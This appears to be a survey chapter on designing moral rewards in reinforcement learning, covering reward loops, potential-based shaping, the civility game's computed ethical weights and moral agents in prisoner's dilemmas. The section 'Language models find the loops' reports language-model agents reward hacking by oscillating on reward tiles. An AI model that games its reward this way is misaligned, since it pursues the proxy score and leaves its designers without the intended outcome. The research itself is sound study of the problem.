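Finishing immediately is worth only 100, so the best policy is to circle. If two hotspots are adjacent, flying back and forth between them is worth 250. Raising the reward for finishing helps only if the new reward is large enough, which means about 280 for a drone twenty steps away with no hotspots on the route. Lowering the discount factor to 0.9 cuts the loop's value to 48, so a drone close to the goal would finish. But it also shrinks distant rewards, so from twenty steps away finishing is worth only about 5 and circling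 is still better. Rigley and colleagues chose the discount factor along with other training settings, partly with an automated search, so a technical setting can determine whether the drone delivers its aid.

Their written rules allow this loop, because a drone receives a reward every time it enters a hotspot, and they mention neither a first-visit rule nor a limit on steps. They adapted their environment from Michael Tinsley's *Gridworld with Q Learning Reinforcement Learning*, in which an episode ends only at a terminal square. But the drones with hand-set values relieved a finite total of damage on each route, so the adapted code may have contained an unstated limit, or the drones may not have learned the best policy.

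Rigley and colleagues say they shifted the modelled disaster and survival rewards below zero to prevent circling. The best square on the map is then worth 0 and every other square has a negative reward, so no loop can earn a positive return, while finishing earns 50. They describe no similar correction for the hotspot bonus, so their comparison tests protection against loops as well as the source of the numbers.

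The shift also penalises long routes, because a drone controls how many steps it takes and the constant is subtracted at each one. In the one-shot games discussed earlier, adding a constant to every payoff changes nothing. Suppose the neediest square on a map is worth 10, so the shift subtracts 10 from every square. A direct route crosses ten squares worth 2 each, and a longer one crosses fourteen squares worth 4 each. Ignoring discounting, the longer route scores 56 before the shift and the direct route scores 20. After the shift, the longer route scores −84 and the direct route −80, so the drone prefers the direct route although it relieves much less damage.

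Another remedy is to reward the drone only for its first visit to each hotspot. The state must then record which of the five hotspots the drone has visited. There are 32 combinations, so the 400 squares become 12,800 states, which is still manageable for a map of this size.

### Bonuses that cannot change the best policy

Randløv and Alstrøm described a similar loop in 1998, in a reinforcement learning agent that was learning to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles around its starting point. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) traced such bugs to the form of the bonus and proved that another form avoids them.

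Their method gives each state *s* a number Φ(*s*), called its potential. The bonus for moving from *s* to the next state *s′* is

$$F = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Over a whole run, the discounted bonuses are $\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)$, then $\gamma^2\Phi(s_2) - \gamma\Phi(s_1)$, and so on. Each positive term cancels the next negative one. If the potentials are bounded, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains, which depends only on where the agent starts. Every policy's return therefore changes by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. Klassen (2016) points out in a lecture on the theorem, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, that near-optimal policies are preserved too.

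If the hotspot has a potential of 10 and every other square has a potential of 0, entering the hotspot now earns a bonus of 9.6. Leaving one step later brings a penalty of 10, which discounting reduces to 9.6, so the two cancel. For a loop that starts somewhere else, the bonuses may not add up to zero. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) corrects the common claim that they always do, and notes that the guarantee requires only that the total be the same for every policy.

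This guarantee makes the method unsuitable for adding a moral value that the task reward lacks. If the highest-reward route scares a herd of elephants or skips a hotspot, it remains the highest-reward route under any potential-based bonus. Such a bonus can only guide learning towards a policy that is already best. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that it has the same effect on learning as changing the agent's initial estimates of its return, which later experience can correct. The guarantee also doesn't cover the speed of learning. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) warns that a badly chosen potential can slow learning without limit.

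Ng and colleagues also proved the converse, that a bonus on transitions is guaranteed to preserve the best policies, whatever the environment's rewards and dynamics, only if it has the potential-based form. The guarantee therefore does not cover a moral term that makes an agent give up task reward for an ethical reason, and the designer has to check for loops some other way.

### Learning the bonus from human behaviour

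Wu and Lin (2018), in *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents*, proposed a moral bonus that changes the best policy. They wanted programmers not to have to list every ethical situation. Their "ethics shaping" compares the agent's policy with one estimated from records of people pursuing various goals. It assumes that most people usually behave ethically.

The size of the adjustment depends on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The agent receives a penalty for an action that people almost never choose, if it chooses that action more often than they do. It receives a bonus for an action that people choose very often, if it chooses that action less often than they do. Otherwise the adjustment is 0. The programmer still chooses four numbers: two constants that set the strength of the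 penalty and the bonus, and two thresholds that define "almost never" and "very often".

In one test, a robot crosses a 10×10 grid to fetch milk. The task reward is 20 for the milk and −1 for every other step. There are 16 babies on the grid, five of them crying. Entering a crying baby's square comforts it, but entering any other baby's square hurts it. The robot has 48,620 shortest routes, all with the same task reward. With ethics shaping, it learned to hurt fewer babies and comfort more, and it comforted more babies than the humans in the data did.

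Wu and Lin simulated those humans with random walks that followed two rules with 95% probability: avoid the quiet babies and comfort adjacent crying ones. The experiment shows that an agent can recover rules from behaviour and plan well around them, but real human records might not contain such clear rules. The bonus stops once the agent chooses the action as often as people do, which helps limit loops. But the method can penalise an unusual act of kindness, since its only evidence that an action is wrong is that people rarely do it.

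### When a written reward is safe to maximise

A hotspot bonus is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the designer's real goal of relieving suffering. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked when an agent can improve its score on a proxy without risking a lower true reward. They call a pair of reward functions hackable if there are two policies such that switching from one to the other raises the expected return under one reward function and lowers it under the other.

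Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each with a true value of 1. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen is safe if the robot's only choice for each room is whether to clean it. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning the other two rooms.

Even the first proxy can be hacked when policies can act randomly. Suppose one policy cleans only the attic, with probability 0.6, while another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic with probability 0.5. The first policy scores higher on the proxy, by 0.6 to 0.5, but the second scores higher on the true values, by 1.5 to 0.6.

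Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens generally. If an agent may choose its actions with any probabilities, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value. The result still holds when only policies that are close to the best, or almost free of randomness, are considered. With a finite set of policies, such as all policies without randomness, a useful unhackable proxy always exists, but finding one requires knowing a lot about the true reward.

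Skalse and colleagues infer that a reward for a narrow task is always hackable with respect to broad human values. Under their definition, a proxy is hackable if it and the true reward rank even one pair of policies in opposite orders. Training may never find those policies, so a hackable reward may never be hacked in practice, and Skalse and colleagues admit that their definition is arguably too strict. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) starts from a proxy that correlates with the true reward under some ordinary policy. As *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates this second definition, hacking is possible when the policy that maximises the proxy earns less true reward than the ordinary policy. The circling drone would still meet this definition if flying straight to the goal relieved more suffering.

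### Language models find the loops

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) tested whether language models fail in similar ways. They converted AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small test environments from 2017, into text. Each environment gives the agent an observed reward, and those designed to test how agents behave under a badly written reward also have a hidden reward that measures what the designer wanted. The prompts described the grid and the available moves but not the goal.

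In Boat Race, an agent earns reward for crossing arrow tiles in the intended direction and is supposed to complete laps. GPT-5-mini ended up repeatedly stepping onto one arrow tile and back. At one point its written reasoning included a remark that it had been oscillating, but it continued. It averaged 12.7 on the hidden reward, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps and averaged 48.4. Some failures of this kind occur because the model hasn't been told the goal. When the researchers told another model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, to complete laps, its hidden reward rose from −9.1 to 22.0.

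Çağatan and Zhao then trained smaller Qwen2.5 models directly on the observed reward. Before training, these models scored badly on both rewards. Afterwards, the 7-billion- and 14-billion-parameter versions earned about 22 in observed reward on Boat Race by moving back and forth, with a hidden score near 0. Qwen3-235B-Thinking had earned only 24 in observed reward by completing laps, so switching from moving back and forth to laps would have raised the trained models' observed reward only slightly. The researchers attribute the failure mainly to exploration: the models were competent enough to find the nearest reward at once and never tried anything better.

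More detailed feedback on each step, prompts to explore, a longer memory and a bonus for varied output all failed to help in the environments where the researchers tried them. None of these methods changed the reward itself. The models were small by the standards of 2026, so stronger ones might explore better. But better exploration cannot help when the loop is the best policy, as with the drone.

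An agent can also score well by mistake. In a test of whether an agent accepts being switched off, Qwen3-235B-Thinking received a high hidden score because it mistook the interruption tile for an object to collect, walked into it and concluded that it had picked the object up.

### An old objection to utilitarianism

Roff (2020), in *Expected Utilitarianism*, argues that reward hacking is "old wine in a new bottle" and that a reinforcement learning agent reasons like a hedonistic act utilitarian, who judges each act by how much pleasure it produces. Jeremy Bentham held that the children's game of pushpin is as good as poetry if it gives as much pleasure. A parent who plays pushpin all day and ignores the children has found an easy source of reward, and we can condemn this only by appealing to some other value. Someone who uses Robert Nozick's experience machine, which provides any pleasant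 experience they want, is like an agent that tampers with its own reward signal. Roff also compares harmful side effects to the complaint that utilitarians will violate one person's rights to benefit others.

The comparison works best for the experience machine, where the signal separates from whatever gave it value, and less well for the drone. The pushpin player enjoys the game, but the drone helps nobody by entering the same hotspot a hundred times, and a utilitarian would object to that as strongly as anyone. The drone's reward is a poor measure of utility, whereas Nozick objects to the theory even when the measure is perfect. Maximising reward doesn't make an agent utilitarian either, since the reward can include a penalty for breaking a promise.

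Roff's proposed remedies come from the same philosophical debates. They include giving the agent several objectives, settling conflicts between them with a constraint or an overriding value such as fairness, and relaxing the demand to maximise. Roff suggests borrowing moderation from virtue ethics, so that an agent can recognise when it has had enough of a reward. For the drone, this could mean a bonus that shrinks with each visit to the same hotspot, provided the state records earlier visits.

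## The civility game: computing how heavy a moral term must be

The rescue drones' rewards were set by trial and error. A research group in Barcelona has tried to calculate such rewards instead. *A Structural Solution to Sequential Moral Dilemmas* (Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, 2020) introduced the group's test case, the public civility game.

Two agents cross a small grid to reach their goals, and a piece of garbage lies in the way. An agent that finds the garbage in front of it can push it away at once, even if it hits the other agent. It can also wait until the other agent has moved on and then push the garbage aside. The civil act, which takes longest, is to push the garbage all the way to a bin. Each agent gets 20 points for reaching its goal, loses 1 for every other step and loses 3 more if the garbage hits it. With a discount factor of 0.7, the average returns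 are:

| | Other civil | Other uncivil |
|---|---|---|
| **Civil** | 5.30, 5.30 | 4.37, 6.38 |
| **Uncivil** | 6.38, 4.37 | 5.45, 5.45 |

As in the prisoner's dilemma, the selfish choice earns an agent more whatever the other does, here by 1.08 points. Unlike in that game, two uncivil agents also earn more than two civil ones (10.90 in total, against 10.60). Mutual civility has the lowest total of the four outcomes, so a utilitarian reward would favour incivility. The payoffs don't include the value of a clean street, so a moral term built only from their sum can't include it either.

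Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues attached their moral term to acts, subtracting 10 points for throwing garbage at the other agent and adding 10 for putting it in the bin. Without these terms, an agent got hurt in 63% of episodes and the garbage reached the bin in 13%. With the penalty alone, nobody got hurt, but the garbage reached the bin only 45% of the time. With both terms, the garbage always reached the bin, and the average trip took 4.08 steps instead of 3.68. The researchers set both values by hand, after checking that civility would earn more reward even in its worst case, and noted that infinitely many other values would work.

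### The nearest rival sets the weight

*Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Environments*, published by the same group a year later, showed how to compute the smallest sufficient weight. In this version of the game, one agent learns and the other follows a fixed rule. There are three separate rewards: the task reward $R_0$, a reward $R_N$ that is negative when the agent breaks a norm, and a reward $R_E$ that is positive when it does something praiseworthy. A policy is ethical if it maximizes the expected return from each of $R_N$ and $R_E$. It is ethical-optimal if it also has the highest task return of all the ethical policies.

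The agent trains on the single reward

$$R_0 + w\,(R_N + R_E)$$

An ethical embedding is a positive weight $w$ at which every optimal policy for this reward is ethical-optimal. The condition must hold for every optimal policy because there may be several, and a learner may settle on any of them.

Suppose an agent has three policies, with the following task and ethical returns:

| Policy | Task | Ethical | Total at *w* = 0.2 | Total at *w* = 1 | Total at *w* = 3 |
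|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Nearly ethical | 9 | 4 | 9.8 | 13 | 21 |
| Fully ethical | 7 | 5 | 8 | 12 | 22 |

As in the prisoner's dilemma, the fully ethical policy scores higher than an alternative only if the weight exceeds the task return lost divided by the ethical return gained. Against the selfish policy, this ratio is 3/5, or 0.6. Against the nearly ethical policy it is 2, because the agent must give up two points of task return for the last point of ethical return. A designer who compares the fully ethical policy only with the selfish one might choose a weight of 1 and would get the nearly ethical agent.

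The civility game has the same pattern:

| Policy | Task return | Penalties | Bonuses | Best when *w* is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throw the garbage at once | 4.67 | −10 | 0 | below 0.24 |
| Avoid hurting anyone | 2.27 | 0 | 0 | between 0.24 and 0.7 |
| Take it to the bin | 0.59 | 0 | 2.4 | above 0.7 |

The civil policy overtakes the violent one at a weight of about 0.33. Between 0.33 and 0.7, however, the agent does even better by hurting nobody and leaving the bin alone.

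### The theorem and the algorithm

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues prove that a sufficient weight exists whenever at least one ethical policy exists. An unethical policy earns less ethical return than an ethical one, so a large enough weight makes it worse overall, and it stays worse at every higher weight. A finite environment has only finitely many deterministic policies, so the designer can take the largest weight that any unethical one requires.

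The proof needs this finiteness. Suppose an agent could choose from a continuous range of actions, and for every small number ε > 0 there were a rival with an ethical return of 5 − ε and a task return of 7 + √ε. The weight would have to exceed 1/√ε to beat that rival, and this bound grows without limit as ε shrinks, so no single weight would be enough.

The other condition is that an ethical policy exists, which is the philosopher's principle that "ought" implies "can". This is a demanding condition because a single policy must both avoid as many violations as possible and collect as much praise as possible. If an agent could reach the bin only by hitting someone with the garbage, no policy could do both and the theorem would not apply.

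The algorithm has three steps:

1. Find the convex hull, which is the set of policies that are best for at least one weight.
2. Pick out the policies on the hull with the highest ethical return.
3. Find a weight at which these beat every other policy on the hull, from every starting state.

The first step takes most of the computing time. It also discards compromises that are never best at any weight, which is harmless here because the ethical-optimal policy is always on the hull. For the civility game, the algorithm gives a threshold of 0.7, and the researchers suggest a weight of 0.71. An agent learned to take the garbage to the bin when trained in the resulting environment with Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a running estimate of the return from each action in each state.

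### What the guarantee leaves open

The theorem takes the ethical reward as given. If a designer used the hotspot bonus from the disaster drone as $R_E$, circling forever would earn the highest ethical return, and the algorithm would find a weight that makes it optimal. The definition of an ethical policy is also very demanding. The group describes praiseworthy acts as good to do but not wrong to omit, yet a policy counts as unethical if it omits one it could have performed.

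In *Learning the value systems of agents with preference-based and inverse reinforcement learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) work on the missing step of learning what agents value instead of writing it down. Someone would still need to check the learned values before an embedding gave them priority over everything else.

A computed weight is also valid only for the environment the designer computed it for. The task returns in the civility game match trips of four steps for the violent policy, five for the harmless one and six for the civil one. If the bin were one step further away, the civil policy would earn its bonus and reach its destination one step later. Its task return would fall from 0.59 to −0.59 and its bonus from 2.4 to 1.68, so the required weight would rise from 0.7 to 1.7. An agent trained with a weight of 0.71 would then push the garbage aside, although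 nothing morally important had changed.

New options can have the same effect. If the agent in the three-policy example found a fourth policy with a task return of 7.5 and an ethical return of 4.9, the required weight would rise from 2 to 5. Deterring a slightly unethical policy can therefore require a much heavier moral term than deterring an outright selfish one.

The guarantee applies to optimal policies, and a real learner may not find one. At a weight of 0.71, the civil policy has a total return of 2.29 and the merely harmless policy has 2.27. Q-learning could detect this difference in a tiny grid, but a learner with slightly inaccurate estimates might choose the wrong policy. A designer can widen the margin by raising the weight, though a very heavy moral term causes other problems.

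### Several learners at once

When several agents learn together, the best policy for one can depend on what the others do. *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for designing ethical multi-agent environments* (Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, 2023) extends the theorem to games where this dependence is largely absent. Each agent must have a single policy that, whatever the others do, earns the highest ethical return and the highest task return among ethical policies. A large enough weight on the ethical reward then makes this policy the agent's best choice however the others behave.

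This condition excludes many of the games in which ethics is difficult. In the trust game, whether player 1 gains by giving up money depends on whether player 2 repays her. Unless the ethical reward already determines what she should do, she has no policy that meets the condition.

To compute the weight, the researchers assume that all the other agents already behave ethically, find the weight that each agent needs, and use the largest for everyone. They could give each agent its own weight, but they consider it unfair to reward agents differently for the same act. Assuming that the others behave ethically works only if that is when an agent needs the strongest incentive. They have in mind cases like a child drowning in a pond, where one rescuer is enough and everyone else can walk on.

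The example is a gathering game in which two agents collect apples and each needs ten to survive. When both reach for the same apple, the more efficient agent gets it. The agents share a donation box. An agent loses 1 ethical point for taking from the box when it already has enough, and gains 0.7 for donating an apple it doesn't need. It also loses 1 point of task reward when it donates, so a weight of about 1.43 on the ethical points is enough to cover the immediate loss. The computed weights were higher, at 1.6 for the efficient agent and 2.6 for the other, presumably because donating also takes time away from gathering. Both agents therefore trained with 2.6.

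Both agents survived in 40% of 50 test runs without the moral term and in every run with it. When the donation box held five apples, adding the term raised the weaker agent's average stock from 8.5 apples to 15.1 and lowered the stronger agent's from 34.5 to 21.4. A larger box made the final shares more equal, because the agents kept donating until it was full.

### Searching for the weight in larger games

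The exact calculation becomes impractical in large environments, so Mayoral-Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues (2025) replace it with a search in *An approximate embedding for designing ethical reinforcement learning environments*. The group also presents this approach in *Automated Ethical Design of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Environments*. They first train agents to put the ethical reward strictly ahead of the task reward, and use these agents' total ethical return as the standard. They then train new agents on the combined reward with a weight halfway between 0 and 10. If the new agents' total ethical return is within 4 points of the standard, they try a lower weight, and otherwise a higher one. They assume that every weight above some threshold works, and they don't prove that the final weight is sufficient.

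They tested the search on a gathering game with five agents and more than 10<sup>64</sup> states. The search took seven training runs for each of two versions of the game. When two of the five agents were efficient gatherers, the resulting weight was 2.5, and the share of runs in which all five survived rose from 10% to 100%. When four were efficient, the weight was about 1.72, and the share rose from 66% to 98%. Weights of 5 or more reduced the agents' task returns and barely improved their ethical returns, so a designer can't simply choose a huge weight to be safe.

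In the version with four efficient agents, however, the weakest agent's task return was −7.9 under the standard policy but −18.1 after training with the computed weight. It probably spent longer without enough apples, since it loses a point for each such step. The five agents' total ethical return was almost the same in both cases, 29.1 and 29.3, so a test based on that total cannot detect that the agent most in need of help is worse off.

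### Reasons in place of rewards

Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, objects to teaching ethics through rewards at all. No moral theory is generally accepted, but a designer who assigns numbers to the outcomes of actions tends to commit the agent to consequentialism. Dargasz proposes an agent that works out its obligations from reasons and pursues its task within those obligations.

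In the main example, a robot must deliver a package across a narrow bridge. Its two rules are to rescue anyone in the water and not to push anyone off the bridge. Each rule applies unless a higher-ranked one overrides it. A "moral judge", such as a group of stakeholders, corrects the robot when it overlooks a reason, and the robot adds the missing rule. Separate components carry out the obligations. For example, one can block forbidden moves, and another has learned how to perform a rescue.

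Dargasz built a prototype, compared it with an agent trained in a Barcelona-style ethical environment, and reports promising first results and some limitations. One advantage is that the rules carry over to any situation with the same morally relevant facts, so a robot with a rule about garbage would still have a reason to use the bin if someone moved the bin a step further away. The thesis also discusses the objection that this framework neglects consequences and their probabilities.

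Defenders of embedding can reply that a reward can also penalise an act, as it does in the civility game, and that a large enough weight gives the norm strict priority over the task. Vishwanath and colleagues found four papers that use the game, all by the Barcelona group, and classified two as consequentialist and two as deontological.

The group's 2023 paper suggests another reply. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues point out that the designer of an environment often can't choose how other people's agents learn. The designer can't install a reasoning module in a visitor's robot but may be able to change what it earns. They make this argument against using agents that handle several objectives themselves, but in their own test such agents also behaved ethically when they put the ethical reward first. The case for embedding therefore depends on who controls the agents. It also assumes that a visiting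 agent responds to the added reward, as it might if the reward were a fine or a subsidy.

The reason-based approach doesn't avoid contested moral judgments either. Dargasz considers a robot that ranks rescuing people above not pushing them, and so pushes one person off the bridge to save another from drowning. Dargasz calls this reasoning arguably sound. Many people who think it wrong to divert a runaway train onto a bystander would disagree and would want the moral judge to reverse the ranking.

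## The repeated prisoner's dilemma: five moral theories as rewards

The Barcelona group calculates how heavily an ethical reward must count against a task reward. In *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023) trained each agent on a moral reward alone, with no task reward to weigh it against. They studied how agents with different moral rewards behave towards one another, and towards a selfish agent, while both players are still learning. They later used some of the same rewards to train language models.

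Their agents are very simple. Before each round, an agent observes both players' previous moves, which gives four possible states. It uses Q-learning, as in the civility game, with one estimate for each move in each state, so everything it learns fits into eight numbers. After taking action $a$ in state $s$, receiving reward $r$ and reaching state $s'$, the agent updates one estimate:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

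The bracket is the gap between the old estimate and what the agent has just experienced. The learning rate $\alpha$ was 0.01, so each update closed 1% of the gap. The discount factor was 0.9, and every estimate started at 0. The agents first moved at random, then relied increasingly on their estimates. There were six kinds of agent, one selfish and five moral. Every pairing played 10,000 rounds of each of three games, and Tennant and colleagues repeated each match 100 times.

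### The formulas and what they reward

In the table, $r_M$ is the moral agent's own payoff in the current round and $r_O$ is the other player's.

| Agent | Reward in each round | What the reward depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | $r_M + r_O$ | both payoffs |
| Deontological | −5 for defecting if the other cooperated in the previous round, otherwise 0 | own move, other's previous move |
| Equality | $1 - \dfrac{\lvert r_M - r_O\rvert}{r_M + r_O}$ | both payoffs |
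| Kindness | 5 for cooperating, otherwise 0 | own move |
| Mixed | $\beta E + (1-\beta)K$ | own move, both payoffs |

In the mixed reward, $E$ is the equality reward and $K$ is the kindness reward, which is 1 for cooperating and 0 for defecting. The weight $\beta$ was 0.5 in the main experiments. The kindness bonus is 1 here instead of 5 because the equality reward never exceeds 1, and a bonus of 5 would have far outweighed it.

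Three of the agents need to know the other player's payoff. In a game with a known payoff table, they can work it out from the moves. Elsewhere this is harder. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) point out in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* that driverless cars from different manufacturers, for example, have no reason to report their objectives to one another. The agents in that paper instead learn to predict their own rewards, then apply the same model to what they see happening to others. In two of three test games, the best of these agents did as well as agents that could read the others' true rewards. The method recovers another agent's reward only if both value the same things. Otherwise it estimates what the observer would have received in the other's place.

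In the 2023 study's prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player 3 and mutual defection gives each 2. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator 1. Four of the moral rewards then have these values:

| Own move / other's move | Utilitarian | Equality | Kindness | Mixed, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate / cooperate | 6 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Cooperate / defect | 5 | 0.4 | 5 | 0.7 |
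| Defect / cooperate | 5 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Defect / defect | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

Like any term that measures only inequality, the equality reward is as high for mutual defection as for mutual cooperation. An agent trained on it does best by matching its partner's move. The utilitarian, kindness and mixed rewards are higher for cooperating, even against a defector. A utilitarian agent that cooperates with a defector loses one point of its payoff, but the defector gains two.

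The deontological reward is missing from the table because it depends on the previous round. It gives nothing for cooperating, so the highest possible return is 0. Many policies achieve this, including unconditional cooperation and tit-for-tat, which defects only after the other player has defected. Two agents that have always defected against each other can also keep defecting without penalty.

### Cooperation among moral agents, exploitation by a selfish one

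In the prisoner's dilemma, the utilitarian, deontological, kindness and mixed agents always ended up cooperating with one another. The selfish agent learned to defect against everyone and exploited these four in every run.

The formula doesn't explain this result for the deontological agent. Its estimates for cooperating and for defecting after the other player defects both start at 0 and stay there, because the reward and the best available future return are both 0. The agent therefore learns no preference between cooperating with a defector and retaliating. It probably cooperated because the software breaks ties in favour of the first move on its list. With a different tie-breaking rule, it might have retaliated, which its norm allows.

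The mixed agent behaved almost exactly like the kindness agent, as expected from the table. Against a defector, cooperating earns a reward of 0.7 and defecting earns 0.5, so the equality term is too weak to change the decision. In a single round, defecting against a defector becomes the better choice only when $\beta$ exceeds 0.625. Tennant and colleagues tried other weights and found that the agent became more defensive only when equality was weighted much more heavily than kindness.

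The selfish agent could exploit every moral agent except the equality agent, because the equality agent defected too. The equality agent also exploited the other moral agents in 15–20% of runs, and two equality agents ended in mutual defection half the time. In all three games, it produced less equality over the whole match than the other moral agents, although it was rewarded only for equality.

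Tennant and colleagues attribute this record to slow learning, since the equality agent gradually moved to full cooperation in longer runs. This explains the exploitation well. An equality agent earns 0.4 by defecting against a cooperator when it could earn 1, so further training should correct the mistake. Slow learning is not a good explanation for mutual defection between two equality agents, because both already receive the maximum reward in every round. Swapping the names of the two moves would not change their rewards, so such pairs should settle on each move about half the time. In a later study of mixed populations, the same researchers attribute the problem to the formula, noting that mutual cooperation and mutual defection both give the players equal payoffs.

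### Two other games and the limits of a simple learner

Each of the other two games removes one reason to defect. In the volunteer's dilemma, also known as chicken, two cooperators get 4 each and two defectors get 1 each, while a lone defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 2. Defecting is tempting but no longer the safe choice. In the stag hunt, two cooperators catch a stag worth 5 to each, and two defectors catch hares worth 2 to each. A lone defector gets 4 and the abandoned partner gets 1, so an agent that is sure its partner will cooperate has no reason to defect.

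Again, the same four moral agents always cooperated with one another. The selfish agent exploited them less often, in about 56% of runs of the volunteer's dilemma and at most 43% of runs of the stag hunt. Two equality agents still ended in mutual defection in 40% and 48% of runs.

Tennant and colleagues attribute the selfish agent's greater cooperation to the change in payoffs, but unfinished learning probably accounts for much of it. Against a partner that always cooperates, a selfish agent should defect in the volunteer's dilemma and cooperate in the stag hunt, because each choice gains it a point per round. It did so in only a little over half the runs of each game. While its partner is moving at random, both moves have an average payoff of 3 in both games, so the agent can't learn from the early rounds which is better. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting is a point better from the start.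 The agent also updates each of its eight estimates only 1,250 times on average, and each update closes 1% of the gap between the estimate and its target.

The percentages are therefore a poor guide to what more capable agents would do. The arithmetic of the formulas is more general, so any agent that maximises the equality reward, however intelligent, has no reason to leave mutual defection. A stronger learner might find such flaws more reliably. These experiments also don't show whether an agent can recognise a moral problem, because the designer has already labelled one move as the kind one. The agent would learn the same policy if the moves were called 0 and 1. Tennant and colleagues acknowledge that their rewards are very simplified versions of the theories.

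The lack of a task reward also limits what one can conclude. The kindness and deontological agents receive nothing for their own payoff, so being exploited does not lower their reward. The experiments therefore do not show how large a bonus or penalty would keep an agent cooperative if it were also rewarded for its own payoff. The Barcelona group's method is better suited to answering that question.

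### Choosing partners in a mixed population

In the first study an agent could not leave a bad partner, but in *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2024) it could. Each population had 16 agents of nine types. These were the selfish agent, four of the moral agents (all but the mixed one), and four antisocial agents, which were rewarded respectively for a low total payoff, betraying cooperators, inequality and any defection. One type made up half of each population, and every other type had one member.

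In each of 30,000 episodes, every agent saw the others' latest moves, picked a partner and played one round of the prisoner's dilemma. A player that cooperated while its partner defected now got 0, and two players that both defected got 1 each. The agents used small neural networks instead of tables.

When most agents were utilitarian or kind, about 70% of moves were cooperative by the end. A deontological majority reached only about 60%, even though the deontological agents cooperated nearly all the time. These agents tended to choose partners that defected, especially those rewarded for defecting or for a low total payoff, and these partners repeatedly exploited them.

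The formula makes this a sensible choice. Agents in this study moved at random 5% of the time, so even those that had learned to cooperate sometimes defected by accident. A deontological agent that did so lost 5 points if its partner had cooperated on its last move, and nothing if the partner had defected. Since cooperating never earned a reward, a cooperative partner brought only a risk of punishment. The deontological agents had the lowest game payoffs of any type but often had high moral rewards. Their choices also gave some of the worst-behaved agents in the population high game payoffs.

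A person who follows the rule "never betray someone who has cooperated" would not normally avoid cooperative people to keep it. The rule makes sense only if dealing with cooperative people is worthwhile, and a reward for mutual cooperation would give an agent a reason to deal with them.

Selfish agents mostly learned to defect in this setting. Their cooperation fell to about 10% even in a population of utilitarians, but among equality agents they cooperated nearly 40% of the time. With the new payoffs, an equality agent gets a reward of 1 when both players make the same move and 0 when they don't, so it has a reason to answer defection with defection. A selfish agent then has something to lose by defecting. But the population with an equality majority cooperated less overall than those with other moral majorities, and its equality came as much from mutual defection as from mutual cooperation.

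### Reciprocity as a defence

If moral agents are so easily exploited, a company or government has a strong reason not to deploy them, and selfish agents may prosper wherever others deploy moral ones. The first study supports this worry, but its moral agents may be exploited more because they don't retaliate than because of their moral values. A patient selfish agent does better by cooperating with a tit-for-tat player than by always defecting. With this study's payoffs and discount factor, cooperating returns 30 and always defecting returns 22.

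A far-sighted utilitarian would also retaliate if it expected this to change its partner's behaviour. Answering a defection with defection lowers the total payoff in that round from 5 to 4, but lasting cooperation afterwards would raise it to 6 per round. The agents in the study could not plan this way, because Q-learning treats the other player as part of the environment and does not predict what that player will learn.

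Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, had already built agents that begin by cooperating, react to exploitation and then try to restore cooperation. Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, developed a version that doesn't require training policies for both players in advance. It learns to predict how the other player will respond to each of its own moves. It then values a move $a_i$ against the other's move $a_j$ as

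$$Q^C(s,a_i,a_j) = Q(s,a_i,a_j) + w\,Q(s,\hat a_j,a_i)$$

where $\hat a_j$ is the predicted response. The last term swaps the players' roles, so the agent estimates what the situation would be worth to it in the other's place. The number $w$ functions much like a moral weight, although the reward itself doesn't change. The method assumes that both players have the same available moves and broadly similar interests.

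The agent learns a second, hostile policy by subtracting the last term instead of adding it. While cooperating, it compares the other player's moves with those its own cooperative policy would make in that player's place, and keeps a running total of how much worse the actual moves are for it. When the total passes a threshold, the agent plays the hostile policy for a fixed number of steps, then resets the total and cooperates again.

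Without the hostile policy, the agent averaged 0.7 points per round in the repeated prisoner's dilemma against a selfish learner, which averaged 3.7. With the policy, the pair's joint payoff rose to 5.99 out of a possible 6, compared with 2 for two selfish learners. The reciprocal agent needed neither the opponent's rewards nor any training before they met, so Morri and colleagues provide good evidence that an agent in this game can cooperate without being defenceless.

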